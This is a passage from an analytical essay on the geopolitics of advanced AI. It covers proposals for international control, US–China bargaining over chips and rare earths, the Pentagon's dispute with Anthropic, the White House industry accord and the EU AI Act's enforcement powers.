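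NPT+ is the easiest to start because it protects the position of the countries that must enforce it. It would also divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it, which might be tolerable if outsiders could use advanced models through an online service. But the design works best if the danger declines as the technology matures. If developers are tempted to take another risk with every new system, limiting their number only delays an accident.

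Verifiable limits would cover more of the danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons in the 1970s, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The treaty did not provide for verification, and the Soviet Union violated it. The United States accepted limits on missile defence while the technology was poor and withdrew from them once the technology looked more promising.

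The condition about substitutes makes this claim hard to refute, since most weapons have some substitute. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles and required intrusive inspections, but each side kept other missiles that could reach many of the same targets. A supporter of AI limits could reasonably cite the treaty as a precedent for verification, but it is a weaker precedent for giving up a capability altogether.

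A country with a large lead will want large concessions before accepting limits, so Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits may be easiest to agree on before anyone pulls far ahead. This contradicts the common belief that a country should first win the race and then negotiate from strength. In the worked example of the monopoly, the leader preferred to use its advantage for four years even though it expected to lose it, which also suggests that limits are harder to agree on once one country is ahead.

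An international monopoly would require less inspection of what each country does with its computers, since the shared body would do the most advanced work. It could also discourage rivals by being far ahead. To guard against its capture, the major powers might place its data centres where any one of those powers could destroy them, or design the hardware so that a large training run needed the consent of several governments. Signore Galilei draws the opposite lesson from 1946, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which of the three designs is most feasible.

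### The AI cartel

The papers in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about how much a lead in AI would benefit a country. James Fearon argues that even AGI would not allow a country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike, or to defend itself fully against one. If he is right, an AI leader would have less coercive power over its main rival than the United States had in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with. Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival's AI to neutralise its own nuclear weapons might still attack first.

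Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage also disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, because governments will misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads developers to neglect safety. Truman's mistake about the Soviet bomb supports Kreps's concern about misjudgement. But that race was both fast and secret, so it offers no evidence that speed brings openness.

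Vaynman and Volpe make the most detailed proposal. They consider limits on AI itself unworkable and suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could require military systems to carry verifiable digital marks, run on distinct hardware or produce explanations of their decisions that auditors can check. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to accept the same standards, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group make nuclear exports conditional on safeguards.

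Policy can make military and civilian versions of a technology easier to distinguish, as happened with rockets. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and space launchers looked much alike and used similar sites. The superpowers then moved their missiles into underground silos to survive an attack, while their space agencies kept launching from above ground. By the 1970s, observers could easily tell missiles from space launchers, although nobody had made the change for arms control.

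The missile builders had a military reason for the choices that made their weapons recognisable, but an army may gain nothing from marking its AI systems and may help its enemy find them. Vaynman and Volpe accept that cartel members would be tempted to cheat. They expect the cartel to work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long, any such advantage would be small, and the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. They also assume that the United States and China will stay roughly level.

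These conditions exclude the situation that most worries treaty supporters, in which one side is about to gain a decisive lead. The cartel would leave each country free to develop AI as fast as it liked, so it would do little about the shared danger of a race. It might still give rivals a way to verify narrower agreements, such as a ban on a particular autonomous weapon. It would also give its members bargaining power over outsiders, because they would control access to advanced military systems. The nuclear suppliers kept that power for decades, but they relaxed their rules for an important country in 2008, when they exempted India from restrictions that had long kept it from buying sensitive technology.

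## Observed bargaining between states over chips, minerals and access

Since 2022 the United States and China have withheld goods from each other and then restored some access in exchange for concessions. The United States withholds advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China withholds minerals. Both rely on chokepoints, supply-chain stages controlled by so few suppliers that those suppliers can deny the product to others.

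### How a network hub becomes leverage

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Trade, finance and the internet run through networks, and in many of them most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what goes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

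A government gains little from a hub if it can't give orders to the firms running it. For chips, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has that authority, and it applies US law even to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a chip stays under US rules even inside a foreign-made server.

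Using a chokepoint also gives its targets a reason to fund alternatives. A supplier's share of the gains can collapse when a substitute appears, so the time needed to develop one matters as much as the supplier's market share.

### Who controls the AI supply chain

The times in this table are rough, and most of them rest on how long earlier projects took.

| Stage | Who controls it | How long a substitute might take |
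|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other US firms; Huawei leads in China | Chinese chips are on sale now, but they are weaker and scarce |
| Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | Four years or more for a plant, and longer for a firm new to the process |
| Lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced type | Until about 2030 for China, if its programme goes well |
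| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States | Several years for Chinese makers to match the newest generation |
| Rare earths | China, with about 60% of mining and 90% of refining | Over a decade to cut dependence by a third, in Japan's case |
| Electricity | Each country for itself | Several years for large power plants and grid connections |

TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips. Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are even harder to make, and ASML needed about two decades to bring its extreme ultraviolet machines into mass production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype, and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028 but people close to the project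 thought 2030 was more realistic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has an interest in playing down Chinese progress, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times.

China's strongest position is in minerals. Besides its near-monopoly of gallium, it produces about 80% of the world's natural graphite, according to US government estimates reported in The Straits Times. During a territorial dispute in 2010, China interrupted shipments to Japan of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Japan responded by paying for mines in Australia, building up stocks and finding ways to use less, but its dependence on China for rare earths fell only from about 90% to about 60%.

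Neither China nor the United States can cut off the other's electricity supply, so electricity isn't a chokepoint in the same sense. But China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and a shortage of electricity at home gives American firms a reason to build data centres abroad.

### Compute and the capability gap

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) analyzes data on 500 large AI computing clusters. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's total performance, so the shares are approximate. US companies have invested so heavily since then that China is unlikely to have closed much of the gap.

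These shares are based on where the machines are rather than who uses them. Nvidia chips that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's share, so the figures understate the computing power available to Chinese developers.

The gap in capability looks much smaller. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so analysts often use this figure to measure China's lag. The measure is imperfect because some Chinese models are closed and American firms have unreleased models that outsiders can't test. In January 2026, Epoch compared the two countries directly and estimated that China had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

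A four-month gap is smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. If the compute needed for a given result halves every six months, as in the estimate from computer vision that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute should be about 14 months behind. Chinese developers may be unusually efficient, or they may learn from the outputs of American models. They may also have access to more American chips than the national totals suggest, through smuggling and rented capacity. Stricter controls would widen the gap if access to American chips keeps it small, but would do much less if efficiency does.

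### From the chip controls to the Busan truce

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It asked for nothing in exchange, because the purpose was to keep China behind. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions on equipment in 2023. The US government evidently believed that it could afford to lose the sales and that China had no other supplier.

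When the Biden administration widened its chip controls in December 2024, China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the ban as widely seen as retaliation. It didn't make Washington relax its chip rules. Buyers partly evaded the ban by importing antimony through Thailand and Mexico, much as Chinese buyers evaded the chip controls.

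China's controls on rare earths had more effect. In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks, a shortage of rare-earth magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for several days. The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted those restrictions in July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. The United States had given up a restriction on chip technology in exchange for minerals, which it had previously avoided doing.

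Cutting off magnets does harm sooner than cutting off chips. A car factory stops when its magnets run out, but a country denied the best chips can keep using those it has and falls behind only over months or years. A government whose factories are closing has less time to bargain, so China was better able to wait in 2025, even though chips may matter more in the long run.

In October 2025 China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The new rules also claimed authority over some foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, which closely resembles what BIS does with chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, later that month, China suspended the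 October measures and its mineral ban for about a year. The United States halved a 20% tariff and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Both sides kept their underlying export-control systems. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China's general licensing for the minerals and its ban on supplying the US military remained in force. China can therefore slow shipments without formally breaking the truce. Its officials also learn from licence applications which foreign firms depend on its minerals, an example of the panopticon effect.

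### The changing price of Nvidia's chips

The US also repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China could buy. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the US limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 Trump offered to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. The US government later imposed this charge as a tariff.

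The better offer attracted few buyers. Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built up its own chip industry, and that it remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The lack of orders is weak evidence that China has a good substitute, because a government that wants its domestic chip industry to grow may discourage purchases at home while its companies rent foreign hardware for their most demanding work. Beijing reacted angrily that month when Washington moved to stop Chinese companies renting American chips abroad, which suggests that China still needs them.

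### The truce comes due

The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. In September the two governments agreed to extend it by two months to allow more time for a larger trade deal, according to Reuters' *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026). On 9 November China extended its pause on the newer rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027.

A week later BIS issued its rule on remote access. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The largest AI clusters contain more than 100,000 chips, so the rule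 covers customers much smaller than the leading developers. But it counts capacity at one data centre or across linked ones, so a company could apparently stay under the limit by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. That would be enough to run many models but of little use for training a frontier one.

China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later without a breakthrough. They did not announce a start date for the tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods that they had already agreed in September, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option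 to contain chip row*.

On 24 November China extended its suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January. The next day the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China. A Chinese spokesman replied that China reserved the right to respond.

China may have held back because retaliation would do it too much harm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that reimposing rare-earth controls would wreck the truce, and that Beijing's priority was to stop further American restrictions. China also had little to lose by waiting. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review, so if the rule took effect as planned on 19 November, most existing contracts could continue until 17 February. China will have two opportunities to renew or withdraw its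 concessions before then.

The order of the deadlines also helps China. The tariff truce ends on 10 January and the suspension of the mineral ban ends on 27 January, so Beijing can see what Washington does about tariffs before deciding on gallium. Public comments on the chip rule close on 19 January, so China can press for changes while it can still threaten to reinstate the ban. These short extensions look more like a way to preserve that threat than a retreat, but if China renewed the suspension again in January after the tariffs had taken effect, that would suggest it is reluctant to carry out the threat.

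### Denying chips and trading them

US policy has tried both to keep chips from China and to get something in return for selling them. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) calls these strategies control and leverage. He interviewed dozens of officials, company representatives and analysts about where the United States should export AI technology. Supporters of control want to limit exports to a few close allies. Supporters of leverage would sell to other states in return for concessions, such as better security for AI models or weaker ties to Huawei. A third group wants to sell widely and quickly so that American technology becomes the standard.

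Suppose access to US chips is worth 30 more to China than its best alternative, and the United States values the security it would lose by supplying them at 20. Any concession worth between 20 and 30 would leave both better off, and the Nash bargaining solution is a concession worth 25. If the United States values the lost security at 35 instead, no concession would benefit both, and it should refuse to sell, because China would offer at most 30.

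The two strategies also require China to believe opposite things. Denial discourages China from bargaining only if it thinks no concession will ever get it the chip, while a sale requires it to think that one will. A government that changes its policy every few months can't convince China of either. If China expects a later cut-off, or thinks that imports will hold back its own chipmakers, it might value access at 12 less, or 18. That is less than the United States needs, so no deal is possible. The weak demand for the H200 fits this explanation.

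Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly against relying on chips. Smugglers supply China through third countries, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. It adds that the benefits of AI increasingly depend on how widely a country uses it, and wide use often relies on smaller models that don't need the best chips. Its main example is DeepSeek, which produced a competitive model at a much lower price than American rivals.

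Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. A firm that has managed impressively without more chips might still pay for them if they would improve its results. The argument is therefore stronger against permanently denying chips than against trading them. A chip can have a high price today even if a substitute will be ready in five years, but its owner should then sell soon. Some who favour using chips as leverage give this reason for acting before Chinese production grows.

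Good bargaining also requires judging accurately how much to ask for. Winter-Levy warns that the United States could give away strategic technology for minor concessions, or demand too much and drive customers to China. Negotiations also take time, and American firms want to establish themselves in foreign markets quickly. One person in the industry told him that limits on the number of chips for each country would work as a "trustometer", showing each government how much Washington trusted it.

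Domestic politics also makes it harder to offer a reliable deal. BIS described the November rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats that wording as a sign of a split within the government. The law firm also notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to change the law. A court might therefore overturn the rule. Congress has pushed for tighter controls, which could help a president who wants to refuse concessions but would hurt one who wants to offer them.

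Chatham House recommends controlling several things at once, including cloud access to computing power. The November rule moves in that direction, and it makes evasion harder because officials are looking for more than smuggled chips. Chatham House also stresses that allies need to apply such controls together. A government acting alone leaves gaps between jurisdictions, and suppliers in the middle have their own interests.

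### Suppliers, hosts and brokers

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control stages of chip production that neither superpower can quickly replace. In the coalition models they could claim a large share of the gains, but in practice they have often adjusted to American policy. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington legal authority over many of its sales. South Korean firms need US equipment for their memory plants in China, and at the start of 2026 yearly American approvals replaced their standing exemption. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and it will become easier to replace as TSMC, which has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, moves more of its advanced production there.

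China can also put pressure on countries that supply chipmaking equipment. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. The Netherlands hosts the only maker of the world's most advanced lithography machines, yet it gave way over some of the cheapest chips in a car. Its control over those machines gave it strong leverage, but it could not have used that leverage in this dispute without hurting its own most valuable company and that company's customers.

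The United States needed Dutch and Japanese consent to make the 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment effective, so the two countries have some influence over the scope and timing of restrictions. They would have more if they set a common policy, because each would be harder to threaten as part of a group.

The Gulf states mainly buy chips, but they offer capital, land and energy in return. Writers often call them "swing states" and expect them to gain influence as brokers that both superpowers court. The alternative outcome is managed dependency, in which a state gets access to technology on conditions that its supplier can change without the state's agreement.

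G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates, reportedly had to sell its holdings in Chinese firms and remove Huawei equipment before its partnership with Microsoft could go ahead. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, Microsoft complained about how long the export licences took. This was a poor result for a broker between the United States and China, since G42 gave up its Chinese alternative and then had to wait. Saudi Arabia kept more of its options open by expanding joint ventures with Chinese companies and investing $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and the Saudi firm Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on the condition that both companies meet American security and reporting requirements.

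Southeast Asia fits managed dependency better. Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore did well by serving Chinese customers with American hardware, until the remote-access rule made their position a liability. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States, provided exporters report the buyers and destinations each month. American cloud companies can therefore expand in these countries more easily than local ones. Washington may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia has already said its data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use.

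A state acting as a broker between the superpowers needs a second supplier, and China has not yet had enough advanced chips to be one. Winter-Levy judged in 2024 that China was unlikely to export chips it needed at home. It can more easily offer models and partnerships. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If these partnerships grow to include large numbers of Chinese chips, the swing states will have a real alternative and the United States will find it harder to impose its conditions. Until then, the Gulf states' money and energy give them more bargaining power than their position between the superpowers does.

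### The AI dialogue

The two governments also began to talk about AI's dangers while they were disputing access to hardware. After Trump's visit in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The leaders announced the dialogue during Xi's visit to Washington in September.

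The U.S. and Chinese accounts agree on the main points: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another meeting by the end of November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and lists it seventh of the eight items. Neither account specifies which incidents would require a warning or what the warning should contain.

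Reports conflict on how many AI dialogues the US and China have held. China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, published on 17 November, reported that officials were still expected to hold their first dialogue in Shenzhen. A week earlier, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the same newspaper.

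The Shenzhen summit produced an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. This extends a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal safeguards would be good. When asked what they would be, he said the two had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian-language Realitatea report based on Reuters.

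The military promise is less reliable than the incident channel, which benefits both sides. A state that thinks automated weapons would react faster has a reason to break the promise, and its rival can't easily tell whether a person made a decision. The promise may still help if both governments fear losing control of their own systems.

The dialogue's place in the trade talks is a weakness because Bessent and He are also the lead negotiators on tariffs, and either could threaten to suspend the AI talks to get his way on something else. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. However, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the May summit kept AI and advanced chips out of the new Board of Trade, which deals with "non-sensitive goods". China also didn't cancel the AI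 discussions over the remote-access rule. Two days after threatening countermeasures, it pledged more cooperation on AI in its account of the Shenzhen summit.

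## Observed bargaining among governments, AI firms and universities

Companies own most of the chips and models that the United States and China bargain over, so a government that wants to use or limit this technology has to deal with them. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of total AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023.

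### What each side can withhold

A frontier developer can refuse to sell access to its models or set conditions on their use. It also employs the engineers who could build the next model, and it learns what an unreleased model can do before anyone else. A government finds out only if the firm tells it or lets someone test the model.

Governments can withhold permission and money. A chip maker needs export licences, a data centre needs a grid connection, and engineers need security clearance to work on classified networks. Governments are also large customers, and they can change the law.

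Universities supply trained researchers, basic research and the judgement of experts whose salaries don't depend on selling a model. Withholding any of these puts pressure on firms slowly. A refused export licence can reduce a firm's sales within weeks, but a firm won't notice a smaller intake of doctoral students until that year's students graduate.

### Are AI firms geopolitical actors?

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue that the companies building AI are geopolitical actors in their own right. They describe a "technopolar" order in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. Outside China, they wrote, a handful of firms decided what AI models could do and who could use them, and would largely determine AI's direction for the next few years whatever Brussels or Washington did. They concluded that firms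 should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. Suleyman ran an AI company, Inflection AI, when he co-wrote this, so he was arguing for a role for firms like his own.

In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes the same shift from public to private hands, but he attributes the problem to incentives: the more leverage actors have to regulate AI, the less interest they have in doing so. Most states, he writes, fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. He adds that international organisations are badly designed for dealing with companies, so governments must either give the companies a seat at the table or break them up.

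If Bremmer and Suleyman are right, a firm should be able to refuse its own government something important and survive. In 2026 Anthropic tried.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The department's position, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes it, was that private vendors should not dictate how it uses technology it has bought. The two sides then made these moves in 2026:

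- **February.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply its technology. Days later, on 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.
- **March and April.** The department issued formal notices under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation.
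- **August.** Lin ruled that the designation before her was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also ruled against orders by eight other agencies to stop using Claude.
- **September.** On the 25th the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one.
- **October and November.** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

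The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand. Judge Lin found no sign that officials truly feared sabotage. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she pointed out that the government had just considered forcing Anthropic to supply its model, so it evidently thought the model essential. The Washington majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), and Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

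Anthropic has kept its two limits but lost the department as a customer. The department can bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The department's contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.25% of that amount.

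The department also had alternatives to Anthropic. By June it had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors, and a senior official said the switch to OpenAI's and Google's models was causing minimal disruption, though he had a strong incentive to say so. Because both sides had good outside options, neither had much reason to give way.

The supply-chain designation was an attempt to worsen Anthropic's outside option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude is worth 10 more to the department than the next-best model, or 8 more with the two limits. The contract is worth 5 to Anthropic, but removing the limits would reduce that value by 12, because Anthropic would lose staff and customers and objects to the change itself. A contract with the limits would benefit both sides. A contract without them would leave Anthropic 7 worse off than no contract, so it will agree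 only if refusing would do it more than 7 in harm. If blacklisting would do 10 in harm, it should give in. If it expects the courts to undo half the damage, the harm falls to 5 and it should hold out.

In this example the department loses the 8 it could have had by accepting the limits, which makes sense only if it expects other suppliers to take note. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". But the lesson for other suppliers is unclear, because OpenAI has similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The wording may differ in ways that matter to the department, or the department may care less about the limits than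 about who enforces them or whether a supplier defies it in public.

Anthropic also became harder to replace during the dispute. It released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with very strong hacking abilities. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that these abilities proved AI models were now tools of national strategic consequence. Lin noted that the government kept discussing possible uses of Mythos with Anthropic even though it had called the company a security risk. Anthropic's advantage will last only until a rival offers an equally capable model.

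### Can a government simply compel its firms?

One argument against treating firms as independent players is based on the Defense Production Act. If a state can order its companies to hand over their technology, analysts should count the state and its companies as one player, as they more or less do for China.

The usual reply is that compulsion is costly and slow, and the Pentagon dispute supports it. Hegseth proposed compulsion, but the government chose a boycott. Nine months after the first orders, the courts hadn't settled whether the boycott was lawful. Even in China, Chesterman writes, the government's campaign against the country's technology companies from 2020 to 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their share value, a loss that Washington or Brussels might be unwilling to accept.

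Firms have much less bargaining power when a government wants to stop them from doing something than when it needs their effort. A ban requires only that the firm comply, whereas forcing a firm to build a better model for the army requires effort from engineers who can resign, and the government may not be able to tell whether they are doing their best. Nvidia stopped selling its H20 chip to China when the Trump administration blocked the sales, although its chief executive openly opposes strict controls. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes new federal restrictions on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as a sign that officials are relying more on supply-chain powers.

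This matters for international agreements because most proposals would restrain AI development. A government negotiating a limit on training runs mainly needs the power to stop its firms. Governments use that kind of power best, though the US government would probably need a new law to apply it to training. Firms are more independent when a government wants their active help, so Bremmer and Suleyman's claim fits military procurement better than a treaty to slow AI down. Firms' independence was hardly an issue in early nuclear work because governments owned the technology.

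However, a government has to know what to stop before it can stop a firm. OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, and Broadband Breakfast reports that a June 2026 executive order set up testing run by the National Security Agency. That testing is voluntary, so a firm can still decide how much the government learns.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. That day was also the deadline for the Defense Department and its contractors to remove Anthropic's software from their networks.

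Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an independent outside auditor would check again, and a committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure someone fixed the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so each company can choose its own, though the signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On legislation, the text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later (quoted in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord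 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

Neither side gave up much in the agreement that six firms signed beside the president, though it resembles the arrangement Bremmer and Suleyman recommended. The firms avoided binding rules, and the administration could show that it had responded to a summer of AI security incidents without slowing the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Because the two sides wanted nearly the same thing, their quick agreement is weak evidence of which is stronger.

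Other US authorities can still intervene. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November. US consumer law also forbids deceptive claims, so a company's voluntary promise could have legal consequences if it claims controls the company doesn't have.

### The EU's power to fine

The EU's AI Act began imposing duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. These duties include technical documentation for all models and risk assessments for the most powerful ones. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

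The Commission can begin with a formal request for information. A provider that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer can be fined, even if its model is safe. The Commission can also have experts evaluate the model, and can order the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model may worry firms more than the fine. For example, a company with worldwide revenue of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. If compliance would cost it €500 million and the Commission has a 20% chance of catching a violation, the expected fine is €300 million, so the company would save money by breaking the rules. If the Commission would also withdraw the model, costing the company €3 billion in European profits, the expected loss rises to €900 million and compliance is cheaper.

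Firms can resist regulation. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply. Firms can also keep models out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would do this with its next models that handled both images and text. Withholding models hurts European users and businesses because Europe has few leading models of its own.

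A firm can also ask its home government for help. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that regulate American technology companies. Such a threat turns a dispute between a regulator and a company into one between governments, and the EU has to weigh a fine against its access to chips. This is a reason to treat a firm and its government as allies in some disputes and opponents in others. In 2026, for example, the US government was trying to force Anthropic out of its defence supply chain, but it could still object if the EU fined the company.

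The EU's market gives it the most bargaining power when its demands are easy for firms to meet. Most firms will hand over documents to keep hundreds of millions of customers. They would have much more reason to leave the market, or to ask the US government to intervene, if the EU demanded that they develop AI more slowly.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Firms also bargain with each other, because each fears that slowing down alone will only give its rivals the lead.

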